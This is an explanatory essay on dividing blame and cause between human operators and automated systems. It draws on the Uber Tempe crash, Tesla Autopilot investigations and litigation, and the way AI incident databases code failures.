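The Maricopa County Attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision on charges to Yavapai County. In a March 2019 letter, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, as quoted in Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. She also recommended that police investigate Vasquez further, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. The NTSB published its criticism of the company's safety culture eight months after the letter.

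In September 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as reported in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023). The offence was an "undesignated" felony. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains that the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

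Her lawyers had argued in court that she was looking at a messaging app for Uber's staff while the show was playing, according to Fox News. If so, her employer was partly the source of the distraction. Their argument fits poorly with her statement to investigators that her work phone was on the passenger seat. But the phone in the console was out of the camera's view, so the video did not show what was on its screen. No jury had to decide what she was looking at, because she pleaded guilty.

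Although only the last actor was convicted, Arizona's prosecutors did not necessarily apply a last-actor rule. A decision not to charge a company is a judgment about criminal liability, and a company can contribute to a death without committing a crime.

### The case for blaming the driver

The evidence against Vasquez is strong. Her main task was to monitor the road. She also had to note unusual events on the tablet, but that does not explain where she was looking. She had completed at least three weeks of training, in a programme that included motorised dummies as pedestrians. Uber's rules required her to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and using a phone while operating a car was grounds for dismissal.

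She also didn't need information from the software, because she could look through the windscreen. Four days after the crash, at about the same time of night, a police officer drove the car slowly along the road and could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

An attentive driver would not have had to respond instantly, though Arizona State Law Journal asks whether it is reasonable to expect that of anybody in such a situation. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The lower figure, for a driver who could notice her only once the road straightened 243 feet from the point of impact, is probably too low. The Board appears to have subtracted the time needed to stop from the time to impact, but a braking car covers less distance in a given time than one that keeps its speed. By the Board's measurements,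 the driver could have waited about 2.6 seconds and still stopped in time. The driver may not even have needed to stop, because in most of Volvo's simulations, braking 1.4 seconds before impact slowed the car enough for Herzberg to walk clear.

Vasquez compares badly with the 737 MAX pilots, who were trying to save their aircraft amid alarms they did not understand, because she was not attempting her task at all. Uber should have supervised her better, but an employee who knows a safety rule and understands its purpose should follow it without being watched. Her behaviour was probably not unique, given the 18 operators Uber had caught, which is a good reason to criticise Uber but does little to excuse her.

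### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a **moral crumple zone**, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Elish developed the idea from two older accidents.

In 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor's core melted. They had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept in service a pipe that had been clogging for weeks. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

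Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had recognised the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

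Elish argues that more than scapegoating is involved. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, and US rules make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft. So if an accident results from how the pilot and autopilot interact, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned. The same reasoning applies to the Tempe crash, where Uber's system reported no faults during the trip. It delayed braking, sounded the alarm and planned a slowdown as its designers had intended.

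Elish gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that delivered massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that patients had received no dose. Blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief told a reporter within days that Uber was probably not at fault.

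People outside the machine can also end up in the moral crumple zone. Elish discusses the human drivers who ran into the back of Google's self-driving cars, perhaps because the cars drove more cautiously than those drivers expected. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. People classifying such crashes would normally attribute them to the driver behind, even if the software had braked oddly.

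Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it was less clear what Vasquez had been looking at. The later evidence makes Tempe a weaker example than Three Mile Island, where instruments misled the operators. Vasquez could have taken control at any moment, although the only alarm came a fifth of a second before impact. It is fair to blame her for looking away, but not for the braking delay or the decision to put one person in each car, since she chose neither.

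### Why people are poor monitors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Bainbridge explained why jobs like Vasquez's tend to go wrong, writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers who think people are unreliable try to replace them with automation, but leave operators the tasks that cannot be automated, including taking over when the automation fails. Operators who rarely control the process lose the skills to do so, but need them most when something unusual happens. They also have to check a machine that their employer installed because it does the job better than they can. Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, describes four linked problems for people in this position: complacency, inattention, fading skills and automation bias.

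Bainbridge cited experiments Mackworth published in 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people can sustain visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that alarms were needed to detect rare faults, though somebody would then have to notice if an alarm stopped working. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a system needed a reliable automatic response. If designers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, in her view they should not build the system. Uber's test car had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off and relied on the operator.

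The half-hour limit does not by itself explain Vasquez's behaviour. The show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she did not turn to it after half an hour of careful watching. A city street also has more activity to watch than a dial in a control room.

Her earlier trips are a better explanation. The NTSB cited research in which people were worse at detecting a system's failures when it rarely failed. The prevalence effect would similarly make the hospital's pharmacists miss more errors if the AI improved. After 73 trips on the same route, Vasquez may have felt that watching the road added little. Landsberg drew this conclusion, and thought Uber's managers had grown complacent in the same way when they removed the second operator. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but also described her 26.5-second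 glance as deliberate. Both can be true, because a dull job makes a phone more tempting but doesn't force anyone to look at it.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. That was not an emergency, so she might have reacted faster in one. In Volvo's simulation, the car's collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, which might have given her time to slow down.

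*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that the variability of human performance, which designers often see as a liability, is an indispensable asset, and that few of the usual solutions would work without it. Uber's operators said that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and none of the 37 earlier incidents involved hitting such a pedestrian. Attentive operators may deserve some of the credit, but a list of crashes cannot show how much.

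### Separating blame from cause

Vasquez can deserve most of the blame even if the crash was a joint failure. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility: causing something, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. A factor counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Vasquez's inattention and the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path both meet this test. Uber's decision to disable the Volvo system very probably does too, if the simulations are right.

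A person who causes harm is to blame only if they also failed in a duty or met some other condition. Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, and Uber had a duty to manage the risks of its tests. One can therefore hold Vasquez morally responsible, accept that Uber committed no crime, and still record the software as a cause. Neither her guilt nor the software's failure rules out the other. Porter and colleagues warn that holding only the nearest human answerable can be a form of scapegoating. NHS England advises investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues object that nobody can learn how a harm came about without discussing its causes.

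In practice, judgments of cause and wrongdoing are hard to separate. Knobe and Shapiro found that judgments of wrongdoing influence judgments of cause, and Avery reports that people place most of the fault on the human after a machine hands over control. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. But it still had to decide which failure to call the probable cause and which to call contributing, and the but-for test gives no basis for ranking them.

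Confusing blame with cause also leads to undercounting software as a cause. Porter and colleagues take the standard view that AI systems cannot have legal or moral duties, so they cannot be liable or morally responsible for anything. Coders who fill in a cause field by asking who was to blame may therefore name Vasquez or Uber, but never the software.

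## Tesla crashes and the seconds before impact

Vasquez took the wheel of Uber's test car 0.02 seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg. A form that recorded only who was steering at the moment of impact might show a human driver, although software had been driving throughout the approach. Ordinary cars with driver assistance raise the same problem. If the system switches off a second before a crash, either by itself or because the driver touched the controls, the last entry in the record shows a person driving.

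The best-documented examples involve Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. It combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. It is a "Level 2" system on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, which means it can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The driver doesn't approve the car's actions in advance, and has to notice when the car has done something it shouldn't have.

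### Sixteen crashes into stopped vehicles

NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier crashes. By June 2022 it had examined 16 such crashes, including some into road maintenance trucks. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), Autopilot on average "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact".

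Futurism said this called into question the crash reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, liked to circulate as evidence that Autopilot was not at fault. The finding is a good reason to distrust any report that records only that Autopilot was off at impact. It does not show that Tesla designed the system to switch off to escape blame, and NHTSA did not allege that. The figure is an average, so Autopilot may have switched off more than a second before impact in some of the 16 crashes.

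The drivers had more time than that. In the crashes with video, the stopped vehicles would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds. NHTSA had detailed data for 11 of the crashes, and in none of them did the driver take evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Yet all 11 cars had registered hands on the steering wheel, so the drivers were passing Tesla's check for attention while failing to watch the road. Nine of them had received no warning to pay attention until the last minute before impact, and four of those had received none at all since they last switched Autopilot on.

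NHTSA also reviewed 191 crashes of various kinds, set 85 aside, and looked for the primary factor in the other 106. In about half, it was the driver's failure to intervene or to do so effectively. In about a quarter, it was the use of Autopilot in conditions that the owner's manual warned about, such as snow or roads with cross traffic. NHTSA wrote that driver misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, especially if the system's design makes the misuse foreseeable. Someone who saw these results only in a single-cause field would conclude that drivers were the main problem, which NHTSA did not.

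### What NHTSA concluded in 2024

When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The table is based on NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
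| Driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Tesla was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the first three groups, which total 467 crashes. The limits of recording only who had control at impact are clearest in the 111 accidental switch-offs. A driver who pulled hard enough on the wheel turned off Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 such crashes NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. The driver was responsible for steering at impact but may not have known it. NHTSA considered driver inattention, coupled with Autopilot's design, the key contributor.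 Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, whereas the other carmakers' systems NHTSA tested let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves.

The evidence against the drivers is strong in the frontal crashes. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them, and in 59 of those an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before the crash. In 82% of the 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked only in the last second. NHTSA accepted that attentive drivers would have avoided many of these crashes.

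NHTSA still concluded that the design was defective, partly because the drivers had met Tesla's criteria for paying attention. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with a system that encouraged them to trust it, and thought that the name "Autopilot" also contributed. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all of its roughly two million cars with Autopilot to improve the warnings. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

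A crash form would record "driver inattention" for most of these frontal crashes. NHTSA treated that inattention as evidence about the car, much as the NTSB had treated the 737 MAX crews' responses as evidence about Boeing's assumptions. People are bad at monitoring systems that usually work, so a company that sells such a system can expect some customers to stop watching.

The investigation did not establish whether Autopilot makes crashes more or less frequent. NHTSA studied crashes, not the miles drivers completed safely with Autopilot on, and said gaps in Tesla's data left the actual crash rate uncertain. Its findings include no comparison of crashes per mile like the one possible for Waymo.

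### The thirty-second window

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Under the current rules, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash involving a Level 2 system such as Autopilot qualifies if somebody dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

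The 30-second window removes most of the problem of late handovers. A system that switches off one or ten seconds before impact still counts as engaged, and so does one that the driver switches off by accident in the 30 seconds before the crash.

But a car travelling at 60 mph covers half a mile in 30 seconds. If a driver leaves a motorway, turns Autopilot off and runs a red light 20 seconds later, killing somebody, the carmaker has to report the crash even if Autopilot had nothing to do with it. The order also covers failed attempts to turn the system on. A crash in which a lorry runs into a Tesla waiting at a junction with Autopilot engaged counts too, if it is severe enough.

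NHTSA's review of 956 crashes gives some idea of how common such reports are. Of those crashes, 510 came from reports that Tesla filed under the order between August 2022 and August 2023. NHTSA set aside 82 of the 510 because another vehicle was at fault and 50 because the crash was unrelated to the investigation or Autopilot was not fully on. Together these make up 26% of the reports, and another 65 had too little information to judge. The total is an overcount only if someone reads it as the number of crashes that Autopilot caused. NHTSA collects the reports to find crashes worth investigating, so it makes sense to collect them broadly. It needs more detail to determine causes, so during the Autopilot investigation it asked when the system had switched on or off in the 30 seconds before each crash, and for any driver action that might have overridden it.

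The reports also miss some crashes, because companies can report only the ones they know about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some manufacturers receive data from their cars almost immediately after a crash, while others may not learn of it unless the owner contacts them. A carmaker whose cars send crash data can therefore appear to have more crashes than a competitor whose cars are no safer. The reports also leave out mileage, so the totals can't be used to calculate crash rates.

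The 2025 amendment, which took effect that June, kept the 30-second window but required less reporting. Companies must report the more serious crashes within five days. They report less serious ones monthly, and only for automated driving systems, the more advanced kind that can do all of the driving under some conditions. Even then, a company usually doesn't have to report a crash that causes $1,000 of damage or less, unless its vehicle hit something or was the only one involved. When a crash involves several companies, normally only one has to report it.

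Needing a tow now makes a crash reportable only if the vehicle has an automated driving system. If a Tesla on Autopilot hits a barrier and needs a tow, but no airbag inflates and nobody goes to hospital, Tesla does not have to report it. A fall in Level 2 reports after June 2025 could therefore be partly due to the new rules. The order runs for three years from April 2025.

### How Tesla counts its own crashes

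Tesla uses a shorter window in its published safety figures, counting a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. That window covers crashes in which the system switches off at the last moment. It would also cover the 43 accidental switch-offs that led to a crash in under five seconds, though perhaps not the other 12 that NHTSA studied.

Tesla's choice of which crashes to count is a bigger weakness than the time window. NHTSA notes that Tesla usually reports miles driven per crash in which an airbag or a similar device, such as a seat belt tensioner, went off. Airbags inflate in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US, so Tesla's rate would look very good beside a rate for all such crashes, even if its cars were no safer than average. Tesla can also miss severe crashes, because a car may have no mobile signal or may lose its antenna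 in the collision. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had never learned of through its data link.

Tesla also publishes a crash rate for its cars without Autopilot, counted in the same way. This comparison is fairer, but Tesla instructs drivers in its manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, which have fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving. A lower rate with Autopilot could therefore reflect the roads more than the software. To separate these effects, Tesla would have to compare similar drivers on similar roads.

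### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was on. It limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. She died, and he was badly hurt.

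According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds and 150 feet before the crash, Autopilot aborted and displayed a visual alert, without recording a reason. A record of who was in control at impact would therefore list only McGee, even though this was an Autopilot crash under Tesla's five-second rule.

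The evidence against McGee is strong even without such a record. He told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at his speed. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. He also said he had known that responding to stop signs was his job, not the car's. The plaintiffs did not dispute that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

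Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that McGee was the "sole cause" of the injuries, that the car was not defective, and that the company had given extensive warnings. Business groups supporting its appeal similarly argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the consequences of such reckless driving, and that manufacturers do not have to make their products foolproof.

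The plaintiffs looked further back than the last five seconds. In the three months that McGee had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot became unavailable because he was not paying attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of the system. It also let drivers use Autopilot on roads like this one, despite what the manual said. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

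The plaintiffs said the car should have had three more safeguards: software that prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these were not industry custom or widely available in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane can make cars stop for hazards that don't exist. These are good arguments about whether Tesla fell below the standard of the time, but they matter less to causation, because a safeguard that few cars had could still have prevented this crash.

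Causation was the harder part of the plaintiffs' case. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for them as an expert, conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that it would be speculative to say otherwise. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. A camera or better braking might still have helped, but there was no way to test that.

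### Dividing the fault

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and awarded another $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

A database field that allows only one cause can't record the jury's split of 67% to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Suppose a coder had to name one party for each of a hundred identical crashes. The coder would choose the driver every time, whether by picking the last actor or the party with more of the fault. The totals would be 100 for drivers and none for Tesla, even though Tesla bore a third of the fault in every crash. Entering the jury's percentages instead would give totals of 67 and 33.

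The percentages reflect how the jury compared the two parties' conduct, and another jury could have divided the fault differently on the same evidence. Like the shares in the hospital example, they do not measure how much harm a repair would prevent. Fixing the car might prevent nearly all such crashes, or very few if most of the drivers would have been on their phones anyway.

Even when a verdict divides the fault, people can summarise it as if there were a single cause. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the foundation argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". That description of the verdict is accurate, but punitive damages depend on how bad Tesla's own conduct was, and McGee's larger share of the fault does not determine that.

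The case also shows how much a division of fault depends on who holds the data. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. McGee's part in the crash was recorded within minutes because he phoned for help, while evidence about the car's part was in files that only an expert could read.

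Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they want it to reverse the punitive award or at least limit it to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

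### Newer cases

A fatal crash in Texas shows why investigators need to know what the driver did as well as whether the system was on. A Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. If Autopilot was on until then, the crash falls within the 30-second window, but the finding suggests that the driver was much more responsible than the software. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, but he pressed it no more than 20% of the way, and both sides agreed that Autopilot was still at least partly on as he approached the junction.

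Federal investigators are now examining Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that can drive on city streets but still requires the driver to supervise. Electrek reported in July 2026 that NHTSA had upgraded its investigation of how the system performs in poor visibility to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles. The Autopilot investigation reached the same stage in June 2022, a year and a half before the recall. Under NHTSA's definition of Level 2, the driver must remain "fully and continuously engaged" in driving. A coder who treats this duty as the whole explanation will find driver failure in nearly every crash that an attentive driver could have prevented, including those in which the software failed to detect what was ahead.

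## How AI incident databases record who failed

NHTSA could ask Tesla for data about the seconds before a crash, but most AI failures are never officially investigated. The public therefore learns about them mainly from news reports. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit catalogue launched in November 2020, collects these reports. It held more than 1,200 incidents when Hoffmann (2025) analysed it in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. Researchers have coded its incidents in several ways, with very different results. Under one scheme, AI was the main cause of 71% of incidents; under another, AI failure played a part in about 45%, and a third scheme has no codes for human failure.

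### How an event becomes a record

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether the event qualifies. According to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, somebody must allege that the event harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did, and that an AI system was "implicated". Nobody has to establish that the AI caused the harm, so editors can record an event soon after it becomes public. However, they often lack technical details, and Paeth and colleagues think some uncertainty about causes is unavoidable.

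Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could enter this as a single incident or as a separate incident for each family.

These decisions affect what a percentage of incidents means. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Only 12 entries from 2025 fully matched, but they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms, because some entries summarised statements about large numbers of users. A count of incidents gives each of those summaries the same weight as an entry about one person.

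### What the coding schemes ask

The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The scheme most like the hospital's form comes from MIT's AI Risk Repository. Its Entity field accepts one value, "AI", "human" or "other", for whatever is "presented as the main cause". In 2026, the database's *MIT* page listed 699 incidents under AI, 281 under human and 8 under other. Software assigned these codes automatically.

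The word "presented" matters because MIT's researchers designed the scheme to sort risks found in papers and other documents, so a coder recorded each document's description of a risk. When the scheme is applied to incidents, the field records what journalists said, or how the software interpreted it. Sidhu and colleagues list adapting such risk categories to real incidents as an unsolved problem.

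The "human" category is also broad, covering people who choose poor training data, design a system to do harm, or use one improperly. A hiring tool that discriminates because its developers chose poor data could fit either "human" or "AI". The count of 281 incidents therefore doesn't measure how often users or reviewers failed.

Some of the codes are hard to reconcile. The Intent field on the same page marks 416 incidents as intentional. Even if all 281 "human" incidents and all 8 "other" ones were intentional, that would leave 127 intentional incidents with AI as the main cause. Those codes make sense for an AI that was itself pursuing a harmful goal, but the scheme treats malicious design and improper use as human causes, so a deepfake scam, for example, should normally count as human.

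The share of incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to classify the database's incidents. The shares of intentional incidents and of fraud and scams also rose, while the share due to AI's lack of capability or robustness fell. The most likely explanation is that scammers found more uses for image and voice generators and journalists reported them. The trend is weak evidence about whether people have become worse at supervising AI.

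Hoffmann works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and her scheme asks how the harm came about. It has six mechanisms:

- **Intentional harm** can come from systems designed to do harm, from the misuse of other systems, or from attacks on AI systems.
- **Unintentional harm** can come from AI failures, from failures of human oversight, or from "integration harm", in which a working system has bad effects in the setting where somebody deploys it.

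In a random sample of 200 incidents, each of which could have several mechanisms, Hoffmann linked 89 (44.5%) to AI failure, more than to any other mechanism. That is well below the 71% from MIT's Entity field, and the sample size cannot explain the gap. The main reason is probably that the two schemes classify different things. If a fraudster uses a voice-cloning tool that works perfectly, Hoffmann counts misuse and no AI failure, but software filling in the Entity field may still enter "AI" because the tool generated the harmful content.

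CSET's earlier scheme records how independently the system was operating, not who was at fault. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page lists three levels: the system acted alone, a person watched and could override it, or it made suggestions for a person to accept. Two annotators classify each incident separately. However, an incident meets CSET's definition of AI harm only if the harm is directly linked to the AI's behaviour, so this scheme too sets aside events to which the AI did not contribute.

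The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme deals only with technology. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) asks annotators to record what a system was for, how it worked and which technical faults contributed. In the first 41 incidents, annotators named an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. They marked every label as "known" or "potential", and slightly more than half were "potential".

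Those markings are an advantage over a form that doesn't distinguish guesses from findings. But annotators fill gaps in a news story by looking up the technical causes that others assigned to similar incidents, so later labels may repeat early mistakes. The scheme also has no category for a careless reviewer or a bad management decision, so a count of its causes can't show whether people or machines fail more often. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives.

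### The English-test case

A British immigration scandal shows how much the schemes can differ on a single incident. In 2014, the BBC programme *Panorama* secretly filmed fraud at a London test centre, where staff supplied fluent speakers to take the Test of English for International Communication in candidates' place. Foreign students could use the test to get a visa. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, asked the test's American provider, Educational Testing Service (ETS), to find out how many people had cheated. ETS used voice recognition software to look for the same voice on several candidates' recordings.

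The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) reports that ETS checked 66,471 tests, 58,458 of them taken in the UK. The software flagged 88% of all the tests. Two trained listeners then checked each flagged recording. They confirmed 58% of the software's findings and had at least some doubt about the other 42%.

ETS also changed some results to fit the pattern at the candidate's test centre. It declared 34,259 results "invalid" in total, 524 more than the listeners had confirmed, apparently because of these changes. In the UK, 33,663 results were invalid and another 22,476 were "questionable", for instance because many other results from the same centre were invalid.

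The Home Office revoked the visas of people with invalid results if it could confirm their identities. By March 2019, it had forcibly removed 2,468 people whose immigration records carried a flag about the test, and at least 11,356 people in all had left the country. Some may have left for other reasons.

ETS reported that 97% of the UK tests had invalid or questionable results, though the counts give 96%. The 97% came from the whole process, including the listeners' checks and the adjustments by test centre. Hoffmann mistakenly writes that the software flagged 97% of the recordings, and adds that the reviewers should have noticed something was wrong. The mistake is understandable, because her source, the BBC's *The English test that ruined thousands of lives* (2022), says only that 97% of the tests "were judged suspicious".

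Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably suffered from automation bias and from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first suggestion. The correction weakens this explanation because the listeners doubted 42% of the software's findings rather than simply approving them, though they may still have approved too many.

It is also unclear how often the software was wrong. A former ETS inspector told the BBC that at some centres, people in another room had controlled the candidates' computers. An immigration barrister suggested that fraudsters might have thrown away honest candidates' answers and uploaded the same faked test for several people. If so, the software correctly matched one voice across several recordings and the listeners correctly confirmed the match, but those candidates were innocent.

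Most people who obtained their recordings found that the voice was not theirs, which we would expect whether they had cheated or somebody had replaced their test. In at least one case the match itself seems to have been wrong. Shakil Rathore, a civil engineer, recognised his own stutter in the recording he had waited three years to get.

An expert the Home Office commissioned in 2016 estimated that fewer than 1% of the accusations were false. By 2019, flagged people had won 3,714 initial appeals and the Home Office 5,563, but these totals don't establish the error rate because tribunals may have allowed some appeals on other grounds. The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS) casework instructions* still tell officials that an accused person needs more than a bare assertion of innocence to cast serious doubt on the results.

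The table gives codes for the case under each scheme. Codes marked "illustrative" are worked out from a scheme's written definitions, and the scheme's makers have not issued them.

| Scheme | Code for the English-test case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, Entity | AI | Published; assigned by software |
| MIT, Intent and Timing | Unintentional; after deployment | Published; assigned by software |
| MIT, type of risk | Lack of capability or robustness | Published; assigned by software |
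| CSET, mechanism | Failure of human oversight | Published as an example by Hoffmann |
| CSET, further mechanism | AI failure | Illustrative |
| CSET's earlier scheme, autonomy | AI makes suggestions for a person to accept | Illustrative |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | False voice matches; recordings attached to the wrong people (both "potential") | Illustrative |
| Last-actor rule | Home Office | Illustrative |
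| First-failure rule | Test-centre staff who arranged the fraud | Illustrative |

The published codes come from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 162* page and from Hoffmann's text. The database's page is based on a single 2022 BBC news story and does not include the National Audit Office's investigation. It names ETS as the developer and user of the AI system, and lists the Home Office only among the parties harmed. One argument for this is that ETS supplied the evidence and its international arm later paid the department a £1.6 million settlement. But the Home Office also cancelled people's visas, often without letting them see the evidence or appeal in Britain, and the database's fields do not show this.

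### Do the schemes follow the last-actor rule?

MIT's code for this case does not blame the last actor, which was the Home Office. The fraud at the test centres came first, and the software came after it but before the listeners, the adjustments and the visa decisions. "Main cause" does not specify a place in the sequence, so a coder can choose whichever failure stands out. Judgments of wrongdoing can therefore influence the code, as Knobe and Shapiro would expect.

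Hoffmann's scheme doesn't follow the last-actor rule either, because it can record an AI failure and an oversight failure together. She uses the fatal Uber crash in Tempe as an example of failed oversight and mentions crashes involving driver-assistance systems under both headings. A last-actor code would usually have recorded only the driver's failure.

The way events enter the database may instead favour the conclusion that the AI was to blame. Of the 119 harms in the hospital's first year, the 100 that began with an AI error could qualify as AI incidents if the press reported them. The other 19 probably would not, because the AI had been right and pharmacists introduced the error. If coders then named the AI as the main cause of the 100, the database would list 100 AI failures and no human ones. The hospital's own forms for the same year list 119 human failures and none by the AI.

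Every incident in the AI Incident Database involves AI, so a high share of AI failures is to be expected. The road-crash survey had the same weakness with human error, because people were driving the cars and were therefore likely to account for a high share of the errors.

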